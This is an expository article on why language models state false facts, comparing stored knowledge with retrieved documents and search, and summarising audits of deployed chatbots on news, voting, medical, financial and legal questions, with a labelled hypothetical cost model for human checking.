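In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do from a single complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal the same information piece by piece. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the pieces appeared together in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop. Models tended to guess at missing details early, offer a full solution too soon, and keep relying on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong.

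The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents, but none tested recall of stored facts. A closed-book question usually needs only one message, so accuracy on such questions may not fall by anywhere near 39 percent. The more relevant risk is that the model gives a false answer early in a conversation and later builds on it.

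## Experiments comparing stored knowledge with retrieved documents

A dialogue model that is unsure of a fact can look it up instead of guessing or abstaining. Since 2021, researchers have compared replies from the same model with and without retrieved documents. The documents prevent many false statements, but models make errors even when the right page is in their input.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

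To study lookup in conversation, researchers need dialogues that record what the speaker read. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected such dialogues in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Pairs of crowdworkers chatted about topics such as Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One, the "apprentice", played a curious learner. The other, the "wizard", saw Wikipedia passages before each turn, clicked the sentence that seemed most useful and used it in a reply.

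The collection has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics. After training, a model takes the wizard's place. Half of the test conversations are on topics from the training conversations, and the other half are on 58 new topics. The new topics test lookup better, because fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model much about them.

People who chatted with the first models rated how much they liked the conversation on a scale of 1 to 5. On new topics, a model that wrote its own replies scored 2.54 without Wikipedia and 2.93 with it, compared with 4.34 for a human partner.

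### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a method that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020. It has four steps:

1. In advance, a program cuts the documents into short passages. A network called an encoder turns each passage $z$ into a list of numbers, $d(z)$, and an index stores all the lists.
2. When the user writes something, another encoder turns the conversation $x$ into a list of the same length, $q(x)$.
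3. The index finds the passages with the highest scores $q(x) \cdot d(z)$, which come from multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Training has adjusted the encoders so that a question and a passage that answers it score highly even if they share few words.
4. The language model reads each of these passages together with the conversation and computes probabilities for the next token.

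One version, RAG-Token, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages with higher scores:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $y$ is the next token and $p(z \mid x)$ is the passage's score converted into a probability. Suppose the user asks when the footballer Thierry Henry was born, and the index returns two passages with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives "1977" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first passage and 0.2 after reading the second, the combined probability is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$.

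Training on human replies also adjusts the conversation encoder, so the system learns to find passages that make a good reply more likely. The passage encodings stay fixed, which avoids encoding all of Wikipedia again.

Another method, Fusion-in-Decoder, pairs each passage with the conversation and processes each pair separately. The decoder, which writes the reply, then uses all the results at once. Many current assistants instead write a search query, receive a list of titles and short extracts called snippets, and choose which pages to open.

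### The first full comparison in dialogue

Shuster, Poff and colleagues tested these methods on Wizard of Wikipedia in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). They fine-tuned BART, with about 400 million parameters, to reply either from the conversation alone or with passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Researchers in their laboratory then judged 100 replies from each system on new topics. They marked a reply as knowledgeable if some of it was correct information and as hallucinated if some of it was false, so a reply could be both. FiD-RAG in the table is Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever trained by the RAG method.

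| System | Passages | Knowledgeable (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Engaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | None | 34.1 | 68.2 | 85.5 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2 | 17.0 | 77.4 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7 | 21.5 | 81.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4 | 19.8 | 81.4 |

Shuster and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of over 60 percent in hallucinated responses. The best system's rate fell by 60.3 percentage points, or 88 percent of the original rate. Even the worst retrieval system cut the rate by 68 percent.

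Without documents, BART wrote that Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct birth year but called him the current manager of Monaco. He had left that job by the time the paper appeared, but the index used a copy of Wikipedia from when he still held it, which shows that a document store can also go out of date.

The researchers also measured how many words a reply shared with the Wikipedia sentence that the human wizard had chosen. With FiD-RAG, this score rose from 17.4 to 29.6 on familiar topics (70 percent) and from 15.0 to 27.8 on new ones (85 percent). The percentage gain was larger on new topics mostly because the score without retrieval was lower there. The absolute gains were similar, at 12.2 points on familiar topics and 12.8 on new ones.

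Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 25 more than doubled FiD-RAG's hallucination rate, perhaps because the model mixed up facts from different passages. Larger models did not necessarily use the passages better. When BlenderBot models were given five passages each, overlap with the wizard's sentence was 23.9 for the model with 90 million parameters and 20.2 for the one with about 3 billion. Shuster and colleagues suggest that the larger model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the documents.

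Retrieval would probably help a current assistant less than these results suggest. BART is tiny by present standards, so it had little stored knowledge. The conversations were also built around sentences from Wikipedia, the same source the systems searched.

### Live search in conversation

An index of Wikipedia leaves out most of the web and cannot supply today's news. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) trained one model to write a search query from the conversation, sent the query to Bing, and had a second model reply using the pages that came back. For training, they collected 9,633 conversations in which the wizard could search the web, and the wizards did so on 85 percent of their turns. LaMDA instead used its toolset to check a reply it had already drafted.

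Crowdworkers then chatted with the system and with a version of BART that had no search, and assessed about 750 replies from each.

| | No search (%) | Live search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Consistent | 66.5 | 76.1 |
| Engaging | 69.9 | 81.4 |

The drop in incorrect replies is small enough to be due to chance. BART without documents was wrong in only 7 percent of replies here, but in 68 percent in the earlier study. The topics and training data differed, but the difference in judges is a more likely explanation. The laboratory researchers could see the relevant Wikipedia sentence, while the crowdworkers were holding a conversation and may have missed plausible errors. Ratings from chat partners are therefore a poor measure of how many false statements search prevents.

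### The same models with search on and off

More recent tests check each answer against a key or a source. Search now prevents most errors on short questions whose answers do not change. Without web access, GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 55 percent on SimpleQA, with 40 percent of its answers wrong, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With search, the same model gets 95.1 percent right, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3 percent of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room to improve.

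Retrieval similarly improves accuracy in longer answers. In biographies of notable people, browsing lowered the share of false claims from 3.7 to 1.0 percent for GPT-5 in thinking mode and from 24.2 to 5.7 percent for the older o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and its *Browsing Enabled* counterpart.

Questions about facts that keep changing are much harder. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 such questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

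| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |

Search helped every model, but GPT-5.4 without search still beat all seven open-weight models with search. Its lead could come partly from newer or more complete stored knowledge and partly from better guessing, and the test does not separate the two.

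HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Except in programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. Averaged over the four subjects, search lowered the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 percent and that of GPT-5.2 in thinking mode from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. The rates without search overstate how often the models got facts wrong, because a true claim with a wrongly remembered reference counts as a failure. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5 to 35.6 percent.

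### When the reply departs from the source

The results for research questions show which kind of error search removes:

| Model | Search | Wrong or invented reference (%) | Claim not supported by the source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | Off | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | On | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0 | 29.5 |

With search on, nearly all the references were real, but in about half of its claims GPT-5.2 still attributed details to them that they did not contain. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. A model that retrieves only a paper's title and abstract may fill in the rest from its weights or invent it, so a working link is weak evidence that the claim beside it is true.

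In 2021, Komeili and colleagues published examples of several failures by their system. It credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", apparently because its sources mentioned other songs the two artists had made together. When asked about a venue called Elsewhere, it left the name out of its search query. In a third conversation, it named the wrong authors for a paper, taking them from a related one. It sometimes retrieved the right page but still wrote a vague reply.

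### Wrong, outdated and false documents

Hu and colleagues re-ran each question a model had answered wrongly to find out which failures matter most in current systems. They first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then gave the model only the pages that contained the answer, and if it succeeded, they added the other search results back. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common problem was distraction, where the model could answer from the right pages alone but failed when conflicting pages were included. Failing to find the right page was less common.

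The researchers then varied the type of distracting page while keeping the amount of distracting text about the same. One question was who had won Album of the Year most often. An outdated page listed Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins each, and a newer page named Taylor Swift, but only as the leader among artists. The researchers also put new dates on old pages and had a language model write false pages, such as one crediting John Hanes with six wins. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

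| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated pages and near misses | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| With redated and false pages as well | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages did fairly little damage, since a model can usually pick the newest page. False pages did much more, even though their web addresses were obviously suspicious, such as "totally-real-news.info". Swapping the addresses of true and false pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, so the models were evidently relying on the address more than the content. A person might do the same when two pages contradict each other, but a dishonest publisher can easily obtain a convincing address.

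### Facts that changed after training

The easiest way to make a retrieved document conflict with what the model learned in training is to ask about something that has changed since. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company officers and drug labels.

When asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

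Search still raised accuracy at judging such claims by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. But with its standard search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of cases. In a further test, seven model configurations received the same search results. Of the answers based only on snippets, 6.4 percent were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. Among the open models, the rates for sports questions were 20.2 and 2.1 percent, respectively.

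Models might open fewer pages for some kinds of question, so this comparison alone does not show that reading pages would have fixed the errors. In a separate, more convincing experiment, the researchers asked three open models to check outdated claims that named an athlete's former club, and counted how often each model accepted them.

| Evidence available | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
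|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results the model could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma corrected every error when it had the page in its input. With search, it failed 14 times, each time without opening a page, so the difficulty was getting the evidence rather than accepting it.

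Qwen accepted only one outdated claim with no evidence, but 16 with search. Stored knowledge is unlikely to have caused most of these errors, because the same weights did not produce them without search. The snippets contained the former club in 70 percent of the sports questions, so Qwen may have taken the answer from there. The athlete's own page probably mentions former clubs too. An outdated answer after a search can therefore come from either an outdated document or the weights.

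Walters and colleagues also looked inside the models while they completed sentences such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". The prompt included his current page, which named Barcelona, and a list of statements that put him at Newcastle. When Qwen failed on such prompts, the new club typically ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers but fell behind in the last few, so the page had influenced the prediction without determining it. A stored fact seems to have overridden the page, but the list in the prompt also named the old club, and the researchers did not change the model's internal numbers to test the cause.

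A user can often catch a stale answer by opening the cited page. When models cited a source for a stale answer to an open question, the source contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers.

### The Tow Center's test of AI search engines

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether commercial search assistants could identify the source of a news excerpt. They gave eight assistants excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

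The assistants answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct and more wrong answers than the free versions because they declined to answer less often.

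The test is harsh and doesn't measure how often assistants get ordinary questions wrong. Few people use an assistant to trace a quotation, and the testers ran each query only once. Some of the publishers also blocked the assistants' web crawlers, which could excuse a failure to find an article but not a confident wrong answer or an invented link. The products have changed a great deal since the test.

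### What stored knowledge still contributes

Looking everything up would be slower than answering from the weights, because search results take time to fetch and process. Luna ran an average of 1.58 searches per question and received about 23 results each time. OpenAI says it also worked to reduce errors in what GPT-5 answers from its own knowledge, partly because many programs that use its models through its developer interface do not browse. Retrieving documents only for obscure entities, as Mallen and colleagues did with GPT-3, is a compromise between speed and accuracy.

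Evidence is mixed on whether retrieved documents make conversation less fluent. Judges found most of Shuster and colleagues' retrieval systems less engaging than BART alone, whereas Komeili and colleagues' users found the searching model more engaging. When Komeili and colleagues trained their model to copy more from its documents, its replies shared more words with the relevant source text but fewer with what a human had actually said.

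A better argument for stored knowledge is that search depends on it. A model needs to know roughly what "Elsewhere" is to include it in a query, and it has to suspect that a company's chief executive has changed before it will open a recent page. It also has to judge what it finds. When Hu and colleagues had models assess each document before answering, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy with false pages present rose from 43.1 to 57.6 percent. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8 to 19.8 percent. Judging sources takes ability, but this experiment cannot show how much of that ability is stored facts and how much is reasoning.

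*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) explores the opposite approach, training models on anonymised text so that they learn to read without learning many facts. A version with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8 percent of questions correctly on Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test, compared with 40.3 percent for an ordinary model. But such models were better calibrated when answering from a supplied text, with an average calibration error of 9.1 percentage points instead of 12.8. They have fewer stored answers that could conflict with the text. Because these tests supplied the text, they do not show whether a model with so few facts could find the right page or recognise a false one.

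## Errors recorded in deployed chatbots and what they imply for use

When a deployed chatbot gives a wrong answer, the error may come from its parameters, from a web page it found or from a misreading of that page. Auditors usually see only the finished answer. They can trace an error to stored knowledge only if search was off, and many audits test the product as the public gets it. Audits are therefore better evidence of how often users get wrong answers than of what causes them.

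### News and civic questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking charity set up in 2026. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then manually graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

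Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases a chatbot clearly contradicted its own earlier answers, and one stopped giving coherent answers.

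If the developer has not updated the model, day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answer to the same question must come from random token sampling or, if the chatbot can search, from different search results. When sampling is the cause, a right answer on one day suggests that the weights store the fact but the model retrieves it unreliably.

*The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots* reports that the share of exam questions that chatbots answered correctly did not differ between two test days, but a chatbot can get the same score on both days and still get different questions wrong each time. The chatbots in that study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced.

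In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about the claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in total. The chatbots that gave misinformation after publication either did not find the correct information or did not use it.

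The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections, on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9 percent of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

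According to Bot Mutiny, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Three of the seven products (Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews) are built around web search, so the 13.9 percent figure does not measure stored knowledge.

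### Medical questions

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The most widely reported audit of such answers appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, Tiller and six colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

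Two experts in each subject rated the answers, working independently according to ScienceAlert. They called an answer problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 30 percent of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic. The chatbots refused only two questions.

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see such errors, because the researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. For example, "Which supplements are best for overall health?" calls for a list whether or not the evidence supports one. Open-ended prompts like this produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed answer, such as whether 5G causes cancer.

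BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the press release for the study, reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That number probably includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers too. If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have only 20 such answers between them, and a gap that large would be inconsistent with the paper's finding that Grok's excess was barely significant (p = 0.038).

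The researchers describe chatbots as working from their training data by default, without access to current information, so many of the errors probably came from the parameters. But the experts also marked answers down for giving unproven treatments the same weight as proven ones, and a model can make that mistake even when it has stored all the relevant facts. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the models as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, all of which have newer successors.

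Newer models made fewer errors in a much smaller test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a test of four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors. No answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

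Eleven questions are too few to show that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that gets 20 percent of such questions wrong would still answer all 11 correctly about one time in twelve. Perplexity's error-free record is also weak evidence about knowledge stored in parameters, since it searches the web before answering.

### Financial questions

In September 2026, Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, published a test of 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. It asked each model every question five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers. The table gives results reported in Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The overall average excludes one retired model.

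| Models and questions | Answers that failed (%) |
|---|---|
| All current models, all questions | 57 |
| All current models, easiest questions | 46 |
| All current models, hard questions | 88 |
| Free models | 63 |
| Paid models | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82 |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (best free model) | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 (best overall) | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5, hard questions | 67 |

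An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. More than half of the failures were omissions, with 18.4 percent of failures leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline and 37.1 percent incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of failures (roughly 3.5 percent of all answers), and outdated guidance made up 2.3 percent (roughly 1.3 percent of all answers).

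The 57 percent figure therefore does not mean that chatbots stated falsehoods in most of their answers. The true share of false statements is higher than those two categories suggest, because about a third of the failures were of other kinds. An answer that omits a deadline can harm a reader as much as one that gives the wrong date.

Saturn set the marking scheme and has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers compete with free chatbots. Randall does not report whether the models could search the web, so the outdated guidance could have come from the weights or from old pages. The models were current in September, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 5.

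### Invented references

Auditors can trace invented references to a model's parameters more easily than most errors, because web pages seldom list papers that do not exist. Some pages now do, because people have published references that chatbots made up. In 2023, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* found that 47 percent of ChatGPT's references were fabricated and only 7 percent were both real and accurate.

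Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked six tools for ten references for each of ten medical prompts. They scored each reference on six bibliographic details and on its relevance, with a higher score meaning more hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing each scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace each scored 1. Google's Bard gave no references.

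Elicit and SciSpace look up papers in scholarly databases, which explains most of their advantage. Bing's chatbot could search the web and still did no better than ChatGPT 3.5, so a tool has to look up the exact item it cites, and access to search alone is not enough.

More recent models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates of 18.2 to 50.0 percent for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0 to 58.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves the reader with no sources to check.

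### Invented court cases

The best-known court case of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York. In March 2023 the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing several nonexistent decisions, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for precedents. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so the invented cases came from its parameters.

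The lawyer tried to verify Varghese by asking ChatGPT whether it was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Asking the same model again is a poor check because it can repeat its mistake. A search of any legal database would quickly have shown that the case did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings.

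In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues put verifiable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases to models without search. GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent. Errors were more common for lower-court cases than for Supreme Court cases, as one would expect for facts that appear less often in training data.

Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents. These tools still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, a rate that includes citations to real cases that did not support the claim. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists will miss this kind of error. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date.

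### How users judge the answers

Errors do more harm when readers cannot spot them, and experiments suggest that an answer's style affects trust more than it should. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested the effect of style on 477 people. The participants thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants were more likely to believe the information when the chatbot was more conversational.

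Liao and Sundar also tested three ways of prompting people to check: a small warning icon, a button that users had to click to continue, and an optional button. A fourth group saw no prompt. The icon did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the optional button's effect is uncertain.

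Wrong advice can also make people surer of themselves. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reported in July 2026 on five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was regularly wrong, they gave the right answer a third as often and were more than twice as confident. Few people remember such details, so people may defer less to an AI on subjects they know well.

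A link to a source helps only if someone opens it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click links. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, when an answer was outdated, the source it cited usually contradicted it, so anyone who opened the source could have seen most of those errors.

### Which questions to answer from the parameters

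Organisations that deploy a chatbot can decide in advance how it should handle each kind of question. The table lists rules that fit the evidence on storage, recall and retrieval.

| Kind of question | Basis for the answer | Main risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, widely documented fact | Parameters | Small |
| Fact about an obscure person, place or product | A document about that subject | The model never stored the fact or cannot recall it |
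| Fact that may have changed | A recent, dated document | The weights hold the old answer |
| Reference, quotation or court case | A lookup of the exact item | The model invents a plausible one |
| Rule that varies by place or circumstance | The official source for that place | The answer omits an exception |

"Who composed the Enigma Variations?" belongs in the first row, but a question about a little-known detail of the composer's life does not. A question about who is chief executive of a large company belongs in the third row, even though the answer is widely documented, because the person in the post changes.

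For the other rows, the chatbot should show the passage it relied on as well as the link. Few users click the link, and a visible passage lets them catch a claim that the source does not support. If the chatbot finds no suitable source, it should decline to answer.

A human check makes sense when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, as with a court filing, a drug dose or a tax deadline. The checker has to consult a source other than the chatbot. A list of what a complete answer must contain also helps the checker, because omissions were the most common failure in Saturn's test and are harder to notice than false statements.

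General benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot will do a particular job. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the models that Saturn tested on finance, while Claude was the worst chatbot in the voting audit. The two audits may have used different versions of Claude, with different access to search, but a buyer who relied on either result could have chosen badly for the other task. Even within medicine, the chatbots tested in *BMJ Open* did well on vaccines and badly on nutrition.

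A useful test therefore uses questions from the actual work, in users' own words, and covers the local rules and recent changes that matter there. Full Fact's results are a reason to ask each question on several days. The tester should record the model version and whether search was on, then repeat the test when the developer changes either. Without that record, nobody can tell whether fixing a new error requires a better model or a better set of documents.

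### A hypothetical case with 1,000 questions

*The figures in this example are invented.* Suppose an insurance company's chatbot answers 1,000 customer questions a month, and 8 percent of its answers are wrong. An employee can check an answer for \$5 and catches 75 percent of errors. Each error that reaches a customer costs the company \$500 on average.

Let $n$ be the number of answers, $e$ the error rate, $c$ the catch rate, $k$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of a missed error. If staff check everything, the monthly cost is

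$$nk + n\,e\,(1-c)\,L = 1{,}000 \times 5 + 1{,}000 \times 0.08 \times 0.25 \times 500 = \$15{,}000.$$

With no checks, all 80 errors get through and cost \$40,000. Checking an answer is worth the money when the expected saving exceeds the price of the check:

$$e\,c\,L > k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > \frac{k}{cL} = \frac{5}{0.75 \times 500} \approx 1.3\%.$$

Checking every answer may not be worthwhile, even though the average error rate of 8 percent is well above this. Suppose 800 of the questions concern common policies, where the chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time, and 200 concern unusual ones, where it is wrong 36 percent of the time. It then makes $8 + 72 = 80$ errors, so the average is still 8 percent. Checking only the answers about unusual policies lets through 8 errors about common policies and 18 about unusual ones.

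| Policy | Missed errors | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 80 | \$0 | \$40,000 | \$40,000 |
| Check everything | 20 | \$5,000 | \$10,000 | \$15,000 |
| Check unusual questions only | 26 | \$1,000 | \$13,000 | \$14,000 |
| Check everything, but catch only 25% | 60 | \$5,000 | \$30,000 | \$35,000 |

Checking only the unusual questions is slightly cheaper than checking everything, but six more customers get a wrong answer. The last row matters more, because the experiments on users suggest that staff who read fluent, mostly correct answers all day may miss many of the errors. The checks would then save only \$5,000. The company can measure what share of errors staff catch by inserting known errors into the answers they review.

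The company also has to show that the error rate on common questions is below 1.3 percent. If the chatbot answers $m$ randomly chosen test questions without an error, its true error rate is probably below about $3/m$ (with 95 percent confidence), so the company would need to test about 225 common questions and find no errors. Saturn's whole test had 121 questions, and the *BMJ Open* study had 50 per chatbot.

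The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed error. If a missed error costs \$50 instead of \$500, a check pays for itself only when the error rate is above about 13 percent, so the company should still check the unusual questions but would lose money by checking everything. The cost of a missed error also determines the confidence threshold below which the chatbot should abstain.

The calculation leaves out the cost of correcting errors that staff catch, and it treats all errors as equally harmful. In the voting audit, fewer than half of the faulty answers could have misled a voter. An average cost is also a bad basis for decisions when one error in a thousand could injure someone.

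### Comparing a chatbot with other help

An error rate alone cannot show whether people are better off with a chatbot. Many would otherwise ask a friend, search the web or go without an answer, and professionals make mistakes too. This objection applies to most of the audits, which graded chatbots against an ideal answer and had no human take the same test. The interpretation of Saturn's figure of 57 percent depends on whether human advisers, marked by the same all-or-nothing rule, would have failed 40 percent of the time or 80 percent.

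Chatbots have sometimes made fewer errors than experts in studies that compared the two. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, graders marked 17.3 percent of experts' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, a category that included answers missing key information, compared with 5.4 percent of chatbots' answers. They classed 9.8 percent of the experts' answers as potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7 percent of the chatbots'. No answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 were marked incorrect, but 12.5 percent of Llama's were.

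Written answers may favour chatbots, which can easily produce a long and complete reply, while a surgeon filling in a questionnaire may be brief. In a consultation, the surgeon can also ask about the patient's history. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that human answers are accurate.

People outperform chatbots more clearly on references. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reports that studies of published medical papers have found errors in 4 to 48 percent of citations. Most of these are mistakes about real papers, such as a wrong year or page number, and a reader can usually still find the source, which is impossible when the source does not exist.

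A chatbot's accuracy can also differ greatly from that of the people who use it. In a 2025 experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using either a language model or whatever they would normally use at home. The models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but this kind of experiment is a better way to judge a public service than an audit of answers.

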